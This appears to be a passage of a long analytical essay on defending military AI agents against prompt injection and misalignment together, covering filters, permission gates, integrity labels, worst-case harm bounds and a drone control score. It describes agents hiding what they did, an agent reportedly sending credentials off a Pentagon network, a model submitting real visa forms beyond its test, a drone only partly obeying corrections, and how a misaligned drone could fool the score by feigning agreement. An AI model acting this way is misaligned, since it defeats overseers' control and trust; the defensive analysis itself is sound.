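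CaMeL, a stricter design, extracts a plan from the user's request and then limits what untrusted data can influence. Its developers report that it completed 77 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as much text. Tests by He and colleagues found a larger penalty, with about 20 per cent less useful work and five times as much text. A fixed plan suits a bank transfer better than a search for artillery, where each new sighting should change the next step.

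The gate is the defence most likely to stay as strong when both threats are present, because its decisions don't depend on the model's reasons. One weakness is that Progent uses a language model to write and update the policy, and Narisetty and colleagues used the same model for the agent. If that model were misaligned, it would be writing the rules meant to restrain it. The gate also can't stop harmful actions that the policy permits. The brigade's agent must be able to send drones to roads, so a flight to the wrong road breaks no rule. Narisetty and colleagues say the next step is to test attacks that stay within authorised actions.

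The integrity rule would close that gap, but an agent doing intelligence work reads enemy messages all day. It would therefore nearly always be under suspicion, and an officer would have to approve nearly every flight.

Copty and colleagues at Microsoft try to close the gap by checking an agent's conduct against a profile of its mission, permitted tasks, tools, data and prohibited behaviour. They build the profile from the organisation's policies and the agent's configuration. On more than 10,000 AgentDojo runs, the method scored 0.949 at telling harmful from harmless conduct, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A method that compared conduct only with the user's current request scored 0.909.

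In principle this catches misconduct whatever its cause, which is what a defence against both threats needs to do. But Copty and colleagues assume the policies and configuration are authentic, and AgentDojo's attacks are planted instructions. Their AgentDojo score doesn't show whether the method would notice an agent gradually coming to favour trucks, since flying over a road is a plausible part of looking for guns.

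### Tests before deployment

The main check on the model itself is behaviour testing, in which the developer places the model in situations that might bring out misconduct and records what it does. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 relies on such tests. It argues that they found no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, and that the model was unable to undermine the assessment, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks. Unreliability becomes a weaker reason as models improve.

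The tests also work only if the model behaves during them as it would in service. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, it reported that the model remarked on being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that the verdict that Opus 4.8 poses very low risk also relies on behavioural measures of doubtful validity and on AI judges that closely resemble one another. It concludes that the reassurance goes further than the evidence in places, but not that the model is unsafe.

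Hostile inputs make testing harder in a different way, because a test covers the inputs that the developer thought of, and in war an adversary writes some of the inputs afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues' models passed a standard test but misbehaved when a prompt resembled their training data. A good test result therefore estimates a for the kinds of input tested. The developer can infer little about c from it unless they also fed the model the kind of material an enemy would send. Including that material would be fairly simple, since developers already have large collections of injections, but they would have to score the model's own misconduct in those runs as well as its obedience to the planted text.

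### Approval based on the agent's own summary

Military planners often fall back on human approval, with good reason, since an officer knows things that no filter does. But its value depends largely on what the officer sees. Suppose the screen reads "Battery confirmed in wood, request drone 2 north". The officer can judge whether the flight makes sense if the report is true, but the agent wrote the report and may have left out the words "according to an enemy message".

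Either threat alone can corrupt an agent's summary of its own actions. He and colleagues warn that an agent under an attacker's influence can invent a justification for what it has done, so they do not use its explanations as evidence. In many of the thousands of successful attacks in the public competition, the agent's final reply hid what it had done. As for misalignment, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8 is much less likely than its predecessors to leave flaws in its code unreported, which is encouraging but also confirms that the tendency existed.

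With both threats present, the enemy supplies a false claim and the model presents it as fact. The gates described above would not help, because they control only actions. Narisetty and colleagues point out that such gates do not stop a poisoned document from leading to a misleading summary, and CaMeL's developers say that preventing this is not one of their aims.

An obvious fix is to show the officer the original intercept and image next to the request, so the officer can see that the only source is an enemy transmission. The officer then no longer depends on the agent's wording, though the agent may still choose which image to show. The checks also take time. If each takes two minutes and the agent makes 60 requests in a shift, one officer spends two hours on them. Narisetty and colleagues expect officers in that position to tire and start approving by habit, but none of these studies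 measured how often they would.

### When layers fail together

Few engineers would rely on any of these defences alone, and a natural reply to the whole argument is that several imperfect layers can still make a strong defence. They can, to the extent that their failures are not shared. For two layers:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose a filter and an officer each miss 10 per cent of hostile messages. If their mistakes are independent, 1 per cent of hostile messages get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If the officer misses exactly the messages that the filter missed, 10 per cent get through, and the officer has added no protection.

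It is rarely safe to assume that attacks succeed or fail independently of one another, or that layers of defence do. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding work, where 4.7 per cent succeeded at the first attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63.0 per cent within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38 and 99 per cent. The model evidently kept resisting in some cases and gave way early in others. This clustering helped the defender against repeated attempts, but it helps the attacker when there are two layers of defence, because messages that get past one are more likely than average to get past the other.

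A bound that Alpay and Alpay derive shows where misalignment comes in. Let q be the share of cases in which a filter leaves the planted content visible. Let δ be the chance that the model proposes the forbidden action even though the content is gone, and r the share of forbidden proposals that a final check fails to stop. The risk that the action takes place is then at most:

r × [q + (1 − q) × δ]

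With q and r at 10 per cent and δ at 1 per cent, the bound is about 1.1 per cent. Alpay and Alpay assumed a sound model, which would seldom produce a forbidden action unprompted, but a misaligned model might do so more often. If δ were 20 per cent, the bound would rise to 2.8 per cent, and even a perfect filter would only lower it to 2 per cent. If the final check also missed every forbidden proposal, r would be 100 per cent and, with q still at 10 per cent, the bound would be 28 per cent. For that reason, Alpay and Alpay require the final check to be independent.

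The brigade could easily lose that independence without noticing. It might use the same model to act as the agent and to write the agent's rules, or give the officer and the investigators the same summary. Hostile content that reaches the agent may also affect an AI monitor that reads it.

Adding a layer of defence that draws on different evidence gives more protection than adding another of the same kind. For example, the drone's autopilot can keep a flight record that the agent cannot edit. If the drone flew over the northern road, the record would show it, regardless of whether the enemy or the model had sent it there. To measure how much a second layer adds, engineers would have to run hostile messages against a misaligned model, count the missions in which both layers failed, and compare that count with the number expected if the layers failed independently.

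The last column of this table is inferred from how each defence works.

| Defence | What it trusts | Measured against one threat | What remains under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to put orders first | Correct labels; a model whose conduct on clean inputs is acceptable | 8.8% of cases broken within 800 attempts (SecPO) | The model's own misconduct; possibly a weaker priority for orders |
| Filters and detectors | That hostile text is recognisable; a sound model behind the filter | Attacks cut from 45.1% to 3.6%; harmless tasks completed fell from 85% to 40% | The model's own misconduct; false data; claims copied into notes |
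| Tracing an action to its cause | That the cause is either the user or the data | 6.6% against informed attackers; about twice the text | Misconduct credited to the officer's order |
| Rules outside the model | The policy and whoever writes it | Attacks cut from 25.8% to 4.2%; about 15 times the model calls | Harmful actions that the policy permits; misleading reports |
| Tests before deployment | That test inputs and test conduct resemble real ones | No single rate | Misconduct that appears only with enemy material |
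| Approval from the agent's summary | The agent's account of its sources | No rate in these studies | Enemy claims presented as fact |

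## Limiting harm by limiting what the agent can do

A commander who can't find out how likely an agent is to misbehave can still work out how much damage it could do. The commander can assume the agent will do the worst its tools allow, and give it only tools whose worst use the brigade could survive. The limit on the damage is then the same whether the cause is misalignment, an enemy's message, or one making the other worse.

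### The worst-case bound

Let P stand for the agent's permissions, meaning every tool it can use and the limits on each. S(P) is the set of all sequences of actions that those permissions allow. The enemy acts as well, so E is the set of things the enemy could do in the meantime. The bound is the greatest harm H that any combination of the two can produce:

B(P) = max H(s, e), over every s in S(P) and every e in E

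Propensity doesn't appear in this formula. If an agent causes harm in a share c of its missions, the average harm per mission is at most c × B(P). Interaction between misalignment and hostile inputs can raise c, but only as far as 1, so the average can't exceed B(P). Taking away a permission removes sequences from S(P) and adds none, so it can't raise the bound. It also can't reduce the bound to zero while the brigade relies on the agent, because doing nothing is always one of the sequences and can itself cause harm.

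The maximum includes harm from sequences of actions because actions that are harmless alone can cause harm together. Reading the positions of the brigade's patrols is harmless, and so is sending a radio message, but an agent allowed to do both can broadcast the positions.

The table compares two sets of permissions for the agent that reads intercepted messages, assuming the brigade keeps four drones in the air through a 12-hour shift. All the figures are invented.

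| | Broad permissions | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | Any of the four, anywhere in range | One, inside a fixed box |
| Diversions | No limit | Two per shift, 30 minutes each, after which the autopilot resumes its route |
| What it can read | Intercepts and patrol positions | Intercepts |
| Whom it can message | Any unit, by any radio | One officer |
| Most observation lost | 48 drone-hours | 12 drone-hours |
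| Most aircraft lost | 4 | 1 |
| Patrols exposed | All | None |
| Recipients of a false report | Every unit | One officer |

In the worst case under the broad permissions, the agent first sends all four drones into enemy air defences at the start of the shift, which loses 48 drone-hours (4 drones × 12 hours). It then broadcasts the patrol positions and tells every unit that the quarry is empty.

The narrow column is easy to get wrong. Two half-hour diversions seem to cost one drone-hour at most. But an enemy that plants a false report can also place a missile team where the report will send the drone. If the team shoots the drone down early in the shift, the brigade loses the aircraft and its whole 12 hours. Moving the box out of missile range would reduce the bound to one drone-hour, though the agent would also see less. (A planner can also give losses that nobody can reverse, such as the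 aircraft, a budget of their own.)

Drone-hours don't measure lives lost. If the artillery battery opens fire during the only hour when nobody is watching it, that hour may do more harm than all the others together, and the planner has to assume that the agent will choose that hour. Somebody therefore still has to judge how much harm the worst hour could do, and could get this wrong.

The bound also applies to only one agent for one shift. If ten brigades use the narrow permissions and the same model, their agents share its flaws, and the brigades could lose ten drones on the same day. A planner should add up the bounds of agents that share a model.

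An agent with a large bound on the harm it can do may still be safe in practice, and a commander with good evidence about the model might reasonably accept that bound. No such evidence currently exists for military tasks, so the bound is more useful than it would otherwise be.

### The military origins of the idea

Armed forces faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when people with different clearances began to share computers. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* reports that some military systems held information classified above the clearance of some of their users, and that nearly all the projects to build secure systems for classified information included a mathematical model of security in their design. The designers wanted rules that would hold even if some programs on the machine were hostile.

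In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote, such as one that calculates tax. The program can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data to its owner. Lampson saw no general technical solution to the first problem short of certifying the program. He had more hope of preventing leaks, and called the task of constraining a program so that it can't leak the "confinement problem".

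Confining an agent takes more than removing its means of sending messages. Lampson pointed out that a program can leak information through channels that nobody meant to carry it, such as its effect on how busy the computer is. Similarly, an agent flying a drone with no radio could reveal the locations of patrols it knew about by circling over each one while the enemy watched. The narrow permissions therefore withhold the patrols' positions as well as the radio.

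David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who worked for the US Air Force at the MITRE Corporation from 1972, were also concerned with leaks. The Air Force could trust a cleared clerk not to copy a secret file into an unclassified one, but it couldn't trust the clerk's word processor, because somebody might have hidden code in it that made the copy. Bell and LaPadula's rules forbid the copy whether a person or a program attempts it. *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, a textbook, gives the usual summary, "No read up, no write down." A program may not read material above the level it is working at or write to anything below that level.

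In the 1970s Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed the rules to protect integrity, which means keeping trustworthy information free of corruption. In his model, untrustworthy material must not flow up into trusted records or commands. The brigade needs both sets of rules, but Ray (2018), in a university lecture, warns against using one label for both. Secrecy rules let information move only upwards and integrity rules let it move only downwards, so under a single label nothing could move between levels. The labels also need to be separate because an intercepted message may be top secret, since it reveals that the brigade can read the enemy's radio, even though its content deserves no trust at all.

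In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a fault that these rules don't directly address. A company's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write usage statistics to a directory that also held the company's billing records. A user asked the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted on authority from both the company and the user and had no way to distinguish which it was using.

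An agent that obeys a planted order is also a confused deputy, because it uses the brigade's authority to carry out the enemy's request. Hardy's remedy was to attach specific authority to each request, so that users could direct the compiler only to files they had the right to change. Under that arrangement, an enemy message would carry no authority over drones. A misaligned model, however, can deliberately misuse the authority that an officer attaches to a genuine request, and the only protection is for the officer to attach very little.

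Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, take two further ideas from a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. Least privilege means giving a program only the rights its task requires. Complete mediation means checking every access. An ordinary login checks the user once and then allows everything that follows, which is unsuitable for an agent whose trustworthiness can change when it opens a message.

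### An agent that loses authority as it reads

One of Biba's rules deals with exactly this change. Under the low-water-mark rule, a program may read anything, but its own level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read:

new level = min(old level, level of the material)

Suppose the brigade uses four levels. Signed orders from its own officers are at level 3, readings from its aircraft's instruments at 2, reports from other units at 1, and anything an enemy could have written at 0. Drone video must also be at 0, because the enemy can paint words on a roof. A gate outside the model tracks the agent's level and accepts a drone command only when that level is 2 or above.

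| What the agent does | Its level afterwards | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reads an officer's order to watch the quarry | 3 | |
| Reads the drones' positions and fuel | 2 | |
| Asks to send drone 2 to the quarry | 2 | The gate allows it |
| Opens an intercepted message | 0 | |
| Asks to send drone 2 north | 0 | The gate refuses |
| Saves a note about the message | 0 | The memory stores the note at level 0 |
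| Restarts the next day with a new order | 3 | |
| Opens the old note | 0 | The gate will refuse drone commands again |

The gate refuses the flight north whatever the agent's reasons. It would stop a sound agent deceived by the message, a misaligned agent using the message as an excuse, and an agent that had correctly worked out where the battery was. The label on the note also covers enemy content the agent has rewritten in its own words.

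The rule doesn't stop a misaligned model from misusing the permissions it starts with. When the agent asked to send drone 2 to the quarry, it could have asked for the road with the trucks instead, and at level 2 the gate would have allowed it. Purdue University's *CS590U Access Control*, a lecture on Biba's work, explains that a program can't leak a secret it has never read, but it can introduce bad information without having read any, so integrity always requires some trust in the program. Low-water marks therefore limit the harm an agent can do after contact with the enemy, including harm from both threats together, but not before. The harm a misaligned model could do with its starting permissions therefore has to be tolerable.

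Applied strictly, the rule would give a language model no starting authority. Developers train these models on text from the open internet, where the enemy can also publish, so every model has been trained on level 0 material before it receives its first order. Engineers who start an agent at level 3 anyway are choosing to trust its training.

An intelligence agent would spend most of its day at level 0, but splitting the work between two agents helps. One reads intercepts and has no tools, while the other commands drones and never sees an intercept. When the first agent finds a likely position, an officer passes a grid reference to the second. A grid reference is too short and rigid to hold an instruction, so orders planted in an intercept don't reach the second agent. A false position would still get through if the officer believed it. Zhang and colleagues propose something similar for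 office work, with a new agent for each task that receives only the data it needs and is deleted when the task ends. But their design assumes that the user's own agent is benign, and part of the design adjusts its own access rules based on past results. Its fixed firewall would be more dependable against an agent that is both misaligned and fed hostile inputs.

### Nuclear insiders and the two-person rule

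People who protect nuclear material already plan for an insider and an outside attacker at once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines a "design basis threat", the attack that certain nuclear sites must be able to defeat, which includes armed outsiders with inside help. The insider may only pass on information, or may open doors and disable alarms. Sites vet their staff, but planners still assume that a guard is corrupt and work out what that guard's keys would open, rather than multiplying the outside threat by the small chance of corruption.

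The brigade can borrow that habit by treating the agent as the guard, listing what its permissions give it access to, and assuming that the enemy is active at the same time. The comparison is imperfect, because a corrupt guard and a gang have to find and trust each other, whereas a model and an enemy can do joint damage without any contact. This difference is a reason to take the combination more seriously when the insider is an agent.

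The American armed forces also apply a two-person rule to nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each of the two people must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other. An army could similarly require two approvals before a drone leaves its box. It might be tempted to have a second copy of the model give one of them, since a copy is always available and answers in seconds.

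Requiring two copies of one model to approve an action gives less protection than requiring two independent people, because the copies share the same flaws. If one guard in a thousand would go along with a theft, two independent guards would both do so one time in a million. But if one model in a thousand has a flaw that makes it approve bad flights, its copy has the flaw too, so the chance that both approve is still one in a thousand. Hostile inputs make the problem worse, because a message that deceives one copy will probably deceive the other if both read it. Using models from different companies should help, but some injection strategies in the public competition worked across companies. The attack on Hugging Face also showed that agents do not reliably restrain one another.

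A human second approver is independent of the model but may lack the expertise to judge its work. Microsoft used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, to supervise foreign engineers who maintained Pentagon computer systems. ProPublica's *Pentagon Warns Microsoft* reports that the escorts often lacked the expertise to supervise engineers with far greater technical skills. An officer who approves code that an agent has written for a military network could easily have the same problem. The officer can judge a drone flight much better, which is a good reason to require human approval for drone flights first.

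### A contractor's agent on a Pentagon network

These limits depend on knowing what the agent can reach. On 29 October 2026, WIRED reported a case in which, if its sources are right, nobody responsible for the network knew this.

*Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report that a contractor at the consulting firm Accenture connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a system that several intelligence agencies use. The system held sensitive but unclassified information on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, which connects to the internet. The contractor gave the agent their own login so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. This gave the agent administrative access and let it bypass the normal login controls. The agent ran there for two months and appears to have sent the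 login details, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website.

Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit, but it hasn't said who conducted it. The Pentagon declined to comment. The account rests on WIRED's unnamed sources, and later coverage adds no independent confirmation. TechRadar's *'It's 100 percent a national security threat'* calls the leak of login details confirmed, while other outlets use the weaker "appears".

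The outside website had a known flaw that could have let an attacker plant instructions for a coding agent and steal credentials. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* notes that there is no public evidence that anyone exploited it. The reporting also doesn't establish that the agent reached classified networks, or that Accenture broke a duty to report the incident.

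So the case isn't known to involve prompt injection or misalignment. An agent trying to finish its programming task might have sent the same data for an ordinary reason. A worst-case bound doesn't depend on the cause. The agent had administrator rights and a route to the internet, so the bound always included the loss of the passwords and the map.

The contractor apparently let the agent use access that the system had correctly given to a person. The reports don't describe a wrongly set permission. A personal account is unlikely to appear on a list of approved military agents, and IBTimes UK reports that the Pentagon had excluded Claude from its supply chain in March. Anybody who calculated the limit on harm from official documents would have put it at zero for this agent, when the agent could actually do whatever the contractor's login allowed. A login that worked only from the contractor's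 own hardware, expired within hours and covered a single task would have been harder to share with the agent and less damaging if shared.

An agent can also exceed its intended reach without using someone else's login. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code nella rete del Pentagono per due mesi, Accenture nega* describes tests in which Anthropic gave a model a mock government form to fill in. When the mock form didn't work, the model went to the real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August. None was processed, and the department said its systems were not compromised. The testers intended the model to use the mock form, but S(P) contained every website it could open. The task description doesn't show which connections an agent can make, so engineers have to test them to calculate the bound.

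### Useful agents need broad access

An agent with no permissions can do very little harm, but it also can't find enemy artillery. The brigade's agent is valuable for intelligence because it combines sources that people would otherwise search separately, and a planner can't always predict which ones it will need. If the clue to the battery's position is in a neighbouring unit's fuel request, an agent that can read only intercepts will miss it.

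Military policy is moving towards wider access for the same reason. Vincent reports that the Pentagon has turned its main data platform into the War Data Platform, which it bills as the common data foundation for its AI-enabled operations. GovConWire describes the platform as a way to give agents and other applications standardised access to data across the department. Standardised access doesn't have to be unrestricted, and a single platform could make permissions easier to enforce. But it also makes it convenient to give every new agent broad access.

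Another practical weakness of narrow permissions is that people get around them. Zhang and colleagues warn that fixed access rules quickly become inadequate when an agent's plans change as it works, and that users tend to disable security measures that burden them too much. The contractor's reported conduct fits that warning. If a brigade's rules are so tight that officers start lending the agent their own logins, the agent will be able to do more harm than it could have under somewhat looser rules.

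An agent's access to data and its power to act should be limited separately. An agent with wide access to data and almost no tools can still search across sources, and the harm it can do is mainly limited to leaks and bad advice. An agent that can move aircraft needs far less information. Most of the benefit of broad access probably comes from reading, so a brigade could remove many of its agents' powers to act without losing much intelligence. It would lose speed, however, which may be most of an agent's value to a battery that moves every twenty minutes.

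### Permitted actions in the wrong mission

A drone can fly to the wrong road without breaking any safety rule. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, September 2026) studies this problem in robots that take their plans from a language model. In its example, a hospital robot is ordered to deliver medicine to station 101, but its camera picks up a notice saying that the station is closed and that packages should go to station 103. The robot can get there without hitting anybody, so a check for physical safety approves the trip. The paper calls a plan a "safety-compliant mission hijacking" if the robot can carry it out, the safety check accepts it, and at least one step falls outside the mission that the operator authorised.

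Their defence starts with a structured version of the order that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, the numerical limits and an expiry time. The operator signs it cryptographically. An ordinary program then compares every proposed action with the signed mission, and a separate gate checks physical safety. The robot moves only if the action passes both checks. The notice the camera saw can influence what the model proposes, but it can't change the signed destination. If station 101 really has closed, the operator signs a new mission. Each signed mission also works on only one robot, whereas the contractor's login evidently wasn't restricted in that way.

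Unlike most research on prompt injection, the paper assumes that the adversary fully controls the model and can make it propose anything. This assumption covers a model that is both misaligned and under attack, because such a model can do no worse than one the enemy fully controls.

Chepuri and Srivastava tested 11 actions that were physically safe but unauthorised, along with seven legitimate ones. The safety gate alone let all 11 unauthorised actions through. Adding the authorisation gate blocked all 11 and still allowed the robot to carry out the seven legitimate actions. They then ran 240 attacks on two real models, using planted text such as signs and audio transcripts. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the attacker's instructions in 23 of 120 trials, and the small open model Qwen2.5 7B did so in 86 of 120. The authorisation gate rejected all 109 resulting actions.

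The perfect score is good news, but it is less impressive than it looks because the gate compares fields in a form, so once it has rejected one wrong destination it will reject every other. The comparison between the models is more informative, because one followed the attacker almost four times as often as the other, yet no unauthorised actions got through from either. Chepuri and Srivastava call the results preliminary and have not yet tested the system in a full robot simulator.

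The gate let one wrong action through during development. A robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but nobody had written that condition into the mission. The model proposed returning, and the gate accepted. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. False data can also defeat the gate. If the robot's location system reports room 101 while the robot is in room 103, the gate will approve an action in the wrong place, and a drone with a spoofed position would have the same problem. The system can require several signatures for a risky action, but the proof that this works depends on the approvers being independent, so two copies of one model should never provide two of the signatures.

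Reconnaissance is much harder to limit than a hospital delivery, because the pharmacist knows where the medicine should go, whereas the officer is using the agent to find a battery whose location nobody knows. A signed mission to search the northern sector has to include its roads, so the agent can spend all day over the trucks without going outside the mission. Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that the gate enforces the policy the operator signed, even if that policy is too broad. The gate can still keep the drone out of other sectors and away from air defences, but it leaves the agent free to search anywhere else in the assigned sector.

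### Advice to a commander

Some military uses of AI already give it almost no direct power to act. A person interviewed for Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says that Claude appeared only in tightly controlled parts of a classified environment and had no connection to "effectors", so it couldn't issue a weapon command. TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* reports that, according to Pentagon officials, Claude summarised dense reports for analysts and organised logistics data for planning.

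If B(P) counts only what the agent's tools can do, the bound for such a system is near zero. But the officer who reads the summary may command artillery. If the officer acts on it without checking, B(P) should also count what the officer can do, because a false sentence about a wood can get whoever is there shelled. Restricting the agent's tools doesn't prevent this, since writing the summary is the agent's job. This is the most serious objection to relying on worst-case bounds, and it applies to the largest documented group of military uses.

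The army can limit what an officer may do based only on the agent's report. The report might be enough to send a drone to look, while opening fire would require a second source that had not passed through the model, such as a radar track that an analyst had read directly. This rule works whether the report is false because of misalignment or hostile inputs, as long as the second source is separate. An enemy that can spoof the radar as well as the radio will get past it.

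An agent's failure to report a threat is harder to deal with. Lampson was somewhat reassured that a program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its incorrect outputs, which the customer can use to claim compensation. But a false report that the quarry is empty leaves evidence only if somebody goes there. The report also leads to no action, so a rule about second sources never applies, and the brigade may not learn of the mistake until the guns open fire. The brigade could fly a drone over the quarry every six hours, on a timetable that the agent can't change, and have an analyst look at the raw images. The agent could then hide the battery for six hours at most, provided that the analyst can recognise a gun under a net.

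## A surveillance mission worked through

Permissions fixed before a mission limit what a drone can do, but they don't cover how a commander should respond when it starts to follow only part of an order. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a running measure of how much control the commander still has, and demonstrates it on an invented mission in which eight drones, each run by an AI agent, watch a contested river crossing. An enemy feeds the drones false sensor data, and three of them treat a non-existent target as real. When the commander corrects one of those three, it only partly obeys.

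Sahoo stipulated every number in the mission and acknowledges that the measures still need calibrating against real tests. Sahoo also stipulated that the enemy deceived the drone, but the commander would see much the same thing if the drone's model were misaligned instead, or if both were true.

### Six measures and one score

Sahoo lists six ways a commander can lose control of an agent. It may misread an order, or accept a correction without changing much. It may trust its own evidence over the commander's judgment, or take many small steps that together can't be undone. The commander's picture of what it is doing may go out of date. In a group, one agent's odd behaviour may make the others harder to correct.

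Each failure has a measure that runs from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control). The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six:

CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

An average would let five good readings hide a bad one. With the minimum, however, one drone watching the wrong riverbank lowers the score for all eight. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one, and a commander whose other seven drones still obey is arguably in that position.

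Two of the measures do most of the work in this mission. One compares how far a drone changed its behaviour after a correction with how far the commander wanted it to change:

n₂ = min((actual change ÷ intended change) ÷ target, 1)

The other takes the largest gap between the drone's confidence in some assessment and the commander's, and divides it by a maximum:

n₃ = max(1 − largest gap ÷ maximum gap, 0)

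The score determines how much freedom the drones have. Above 0.8 they operate normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8 the commander checks on them more often, and between 0.4 and 0.6 they may take only reversible actions. Between 0.2 and 0.4 they hold position and need permission for each action, and below 0.2 they fall back on a preset routine such as returning to base. Software outside the model enforces these limits, so the model's reasoning can't bypass them.

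### From 0.92 to 0.58 and back

| Measure | Start | 23 min | 28 min | 33 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of orders (n₁) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Effect of corrections (n₂) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Agreement with the commander's assessments (n₃) | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Irreversibility budget left (n₄) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Time since last checkpoint (n₅) | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
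| Share of drones responding properly (n₆) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Control Quality Score** | **0.92** | **0.64** | **0.58** | **0.71** |

At 23 minutes, the false data suggests a high-value target near the crossing. Three drones report high confidence in it, and the agreement measure drops to 0.64. The starting figures imply a maximum gap of 1, so the gap is now 0.36. A gap of that size would occur if a drone were 86 per cent sure of something the commander rated at 50 per cent. The commander schedules more checkpoints and sends the three drones a control probe, a small harmless order that they shouldn't be able to tell from a routine one.

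Five minutes later the commander tells all the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply. The third acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the area. The score falls to 0.58, and all eight drones can no longer do anything irreversible. The 0.58 comes from the gap between what the drone reports believing and what the commander believes, not from the disobedience, since the correction measure is higher, at 0.67.

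A belief reset at 33 minutes raises the score to 0.71. After a scheduled checkpoint at 45 minutes, the score reaches 0.86 and the mission returns to normal.

Some of these figures are inconsistent. A drone that made 40 per cent of a change scores 0.67 only if the target is 0.6, but the other correction figures imply a target of 1. With a target of 1, the drone and the whole formation would each score 0.40, putting the formation at the very bottom of the reversible-actions band. The irreversibility budget had 0.71 left, so the final figure of 0.86 is possible only if somebody topped it up. The share of drones responding properly should arguably have dropped to seven in eight, though that wouldn't have changed the score.

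### Irreversibility budgets

Every tool call has a score between 0 and 1 for how hard it is to undo. Reading a database scores 0, and transmitting permission to release a weapon scores 1. The system adds up the scores, and when the total reaches the budget, the drone must stop and ask a human for new authority. Each drone has a budget of 5.0 and the formation has 25.0, so the eight drones can't all use their full budgets. By 28 minutes, the half-obeying drone has used about 1.45 of its 5.0, partly by repositioning itself and transmitting its assessments.

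Many small authorised steps can add up to a commitment nobody chose, and this catches that where approving each action separately does not. It also keeps a running total in flight, whereas a worst-case bound is calculated before take-off. But a budget of 5.0 would allow five weapon releases before the drone had to request approval, so actions that serious need separate approval.

The budget also barely accounts for neglect. Pointing a camera at the wrong riverbank is fully reversible and uses almost none of the budget, but if a convoy crosses in the meantime, nobody can go back and observe the crossing.

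Another problem is that the detailed design has the agent keep the running total itself, even though Sahoo describes the budget as a hard external constraint. A drone that may be misaligned shouldn't do this counting, and the software that carries out its tool calls can do it just as easily.

### The belief reset

In a partial reset, the commander selects the disputed assessments. The system forces the drone's confidence in them back to neutral, and the drone rebuilds them from sources the commander has approved. This requires provenance data that identifies which assessments came from the false feed. If the false data has spread too widely to isolate, a full reset returns the drone's entire picture of the situation to a verified baseline. In the mission, a partial reset raises the agreement measure to 0.82, and on a later probe the drone makes 88 per cent of the change it should. An audit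 then flags the feed for all eight drones.

The reset changes the information the drone acts on, not its model's parameters. It is a sensible response to deception, but it can't remove a tendency learned in training and can easily hide one. If a drone misbehaves only when there is a tempting target in view, deleting the target also stops the misbehavior.

An enemy can exploit the reset by planting evidence that a good sensor is compromised, so that the commander erases true information. Sahoo calls attacks on the control system "denial-of-governance". The simplest kind only lowers the score. Even if the false target had fooled nobody in command, it would still have reduced the freedom of eight drones for about five minutes.

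### The same mission in four versions

Suppose the misaligned version of the drone learned in training to keep its sensors on high-value targets even when told to leave them. The table gives illustrative results for the mission with each combination of model and data, keeping Sahoo's figures at 28 minutes wherever changing the model or data wouldn't affect them.

| Model and data | What happens by 28 minutes | Score | What a reset would do |
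|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model, true data | No false target appears and the drones need no correction | 0.80 | Nothing to correct |
| Sound model, false data | The drone half obeys and openly reports that it believes in the target | 0.58 | The drone probably recovers |
| Misaligned model, true data | A real lorry stops near the crossing, and the drone half obeys an order to leave it | 0.67 | No false belief to remove, so the conduct continues |
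| Misaligned model, false data | The drone half obeys and either reports its belief or hides it | 0.58 or 0.67 | The drone may recover until the next target appears |

The 0.80 in the first row reflects only the time since the last checkpoint.

A drone with nothing wrong with it could have an innocent reason to obey only partly. The false target is right beside the crossing that the drones have orders to monitor, so a drone that has to ignore one and watch the other might reasonably leave some of its sensors pointing roughly where they were.

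The last row is the troubling one, because the misaligned drone could report that it now agrees with the commander, and its agreement measure might then read 0.95. The lowest reading would be the 0.67 for corrections, so the drones would keep their freedom to take irreversible actions. Nobody would have to hold a review either, since reviews are mandatory only below 0.6. An honest drone that had been deceived would therefore face tighter restrictions than a misaligned one that hid what it was doing.

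Setting the correction target at 1 would fix this problem, because all three troubled versions would then score 0.40 whatever the drone reported. An army that adopted the score should set the target at 1, although the score would still not show which problem was present.

### What can be measured without the drone's help

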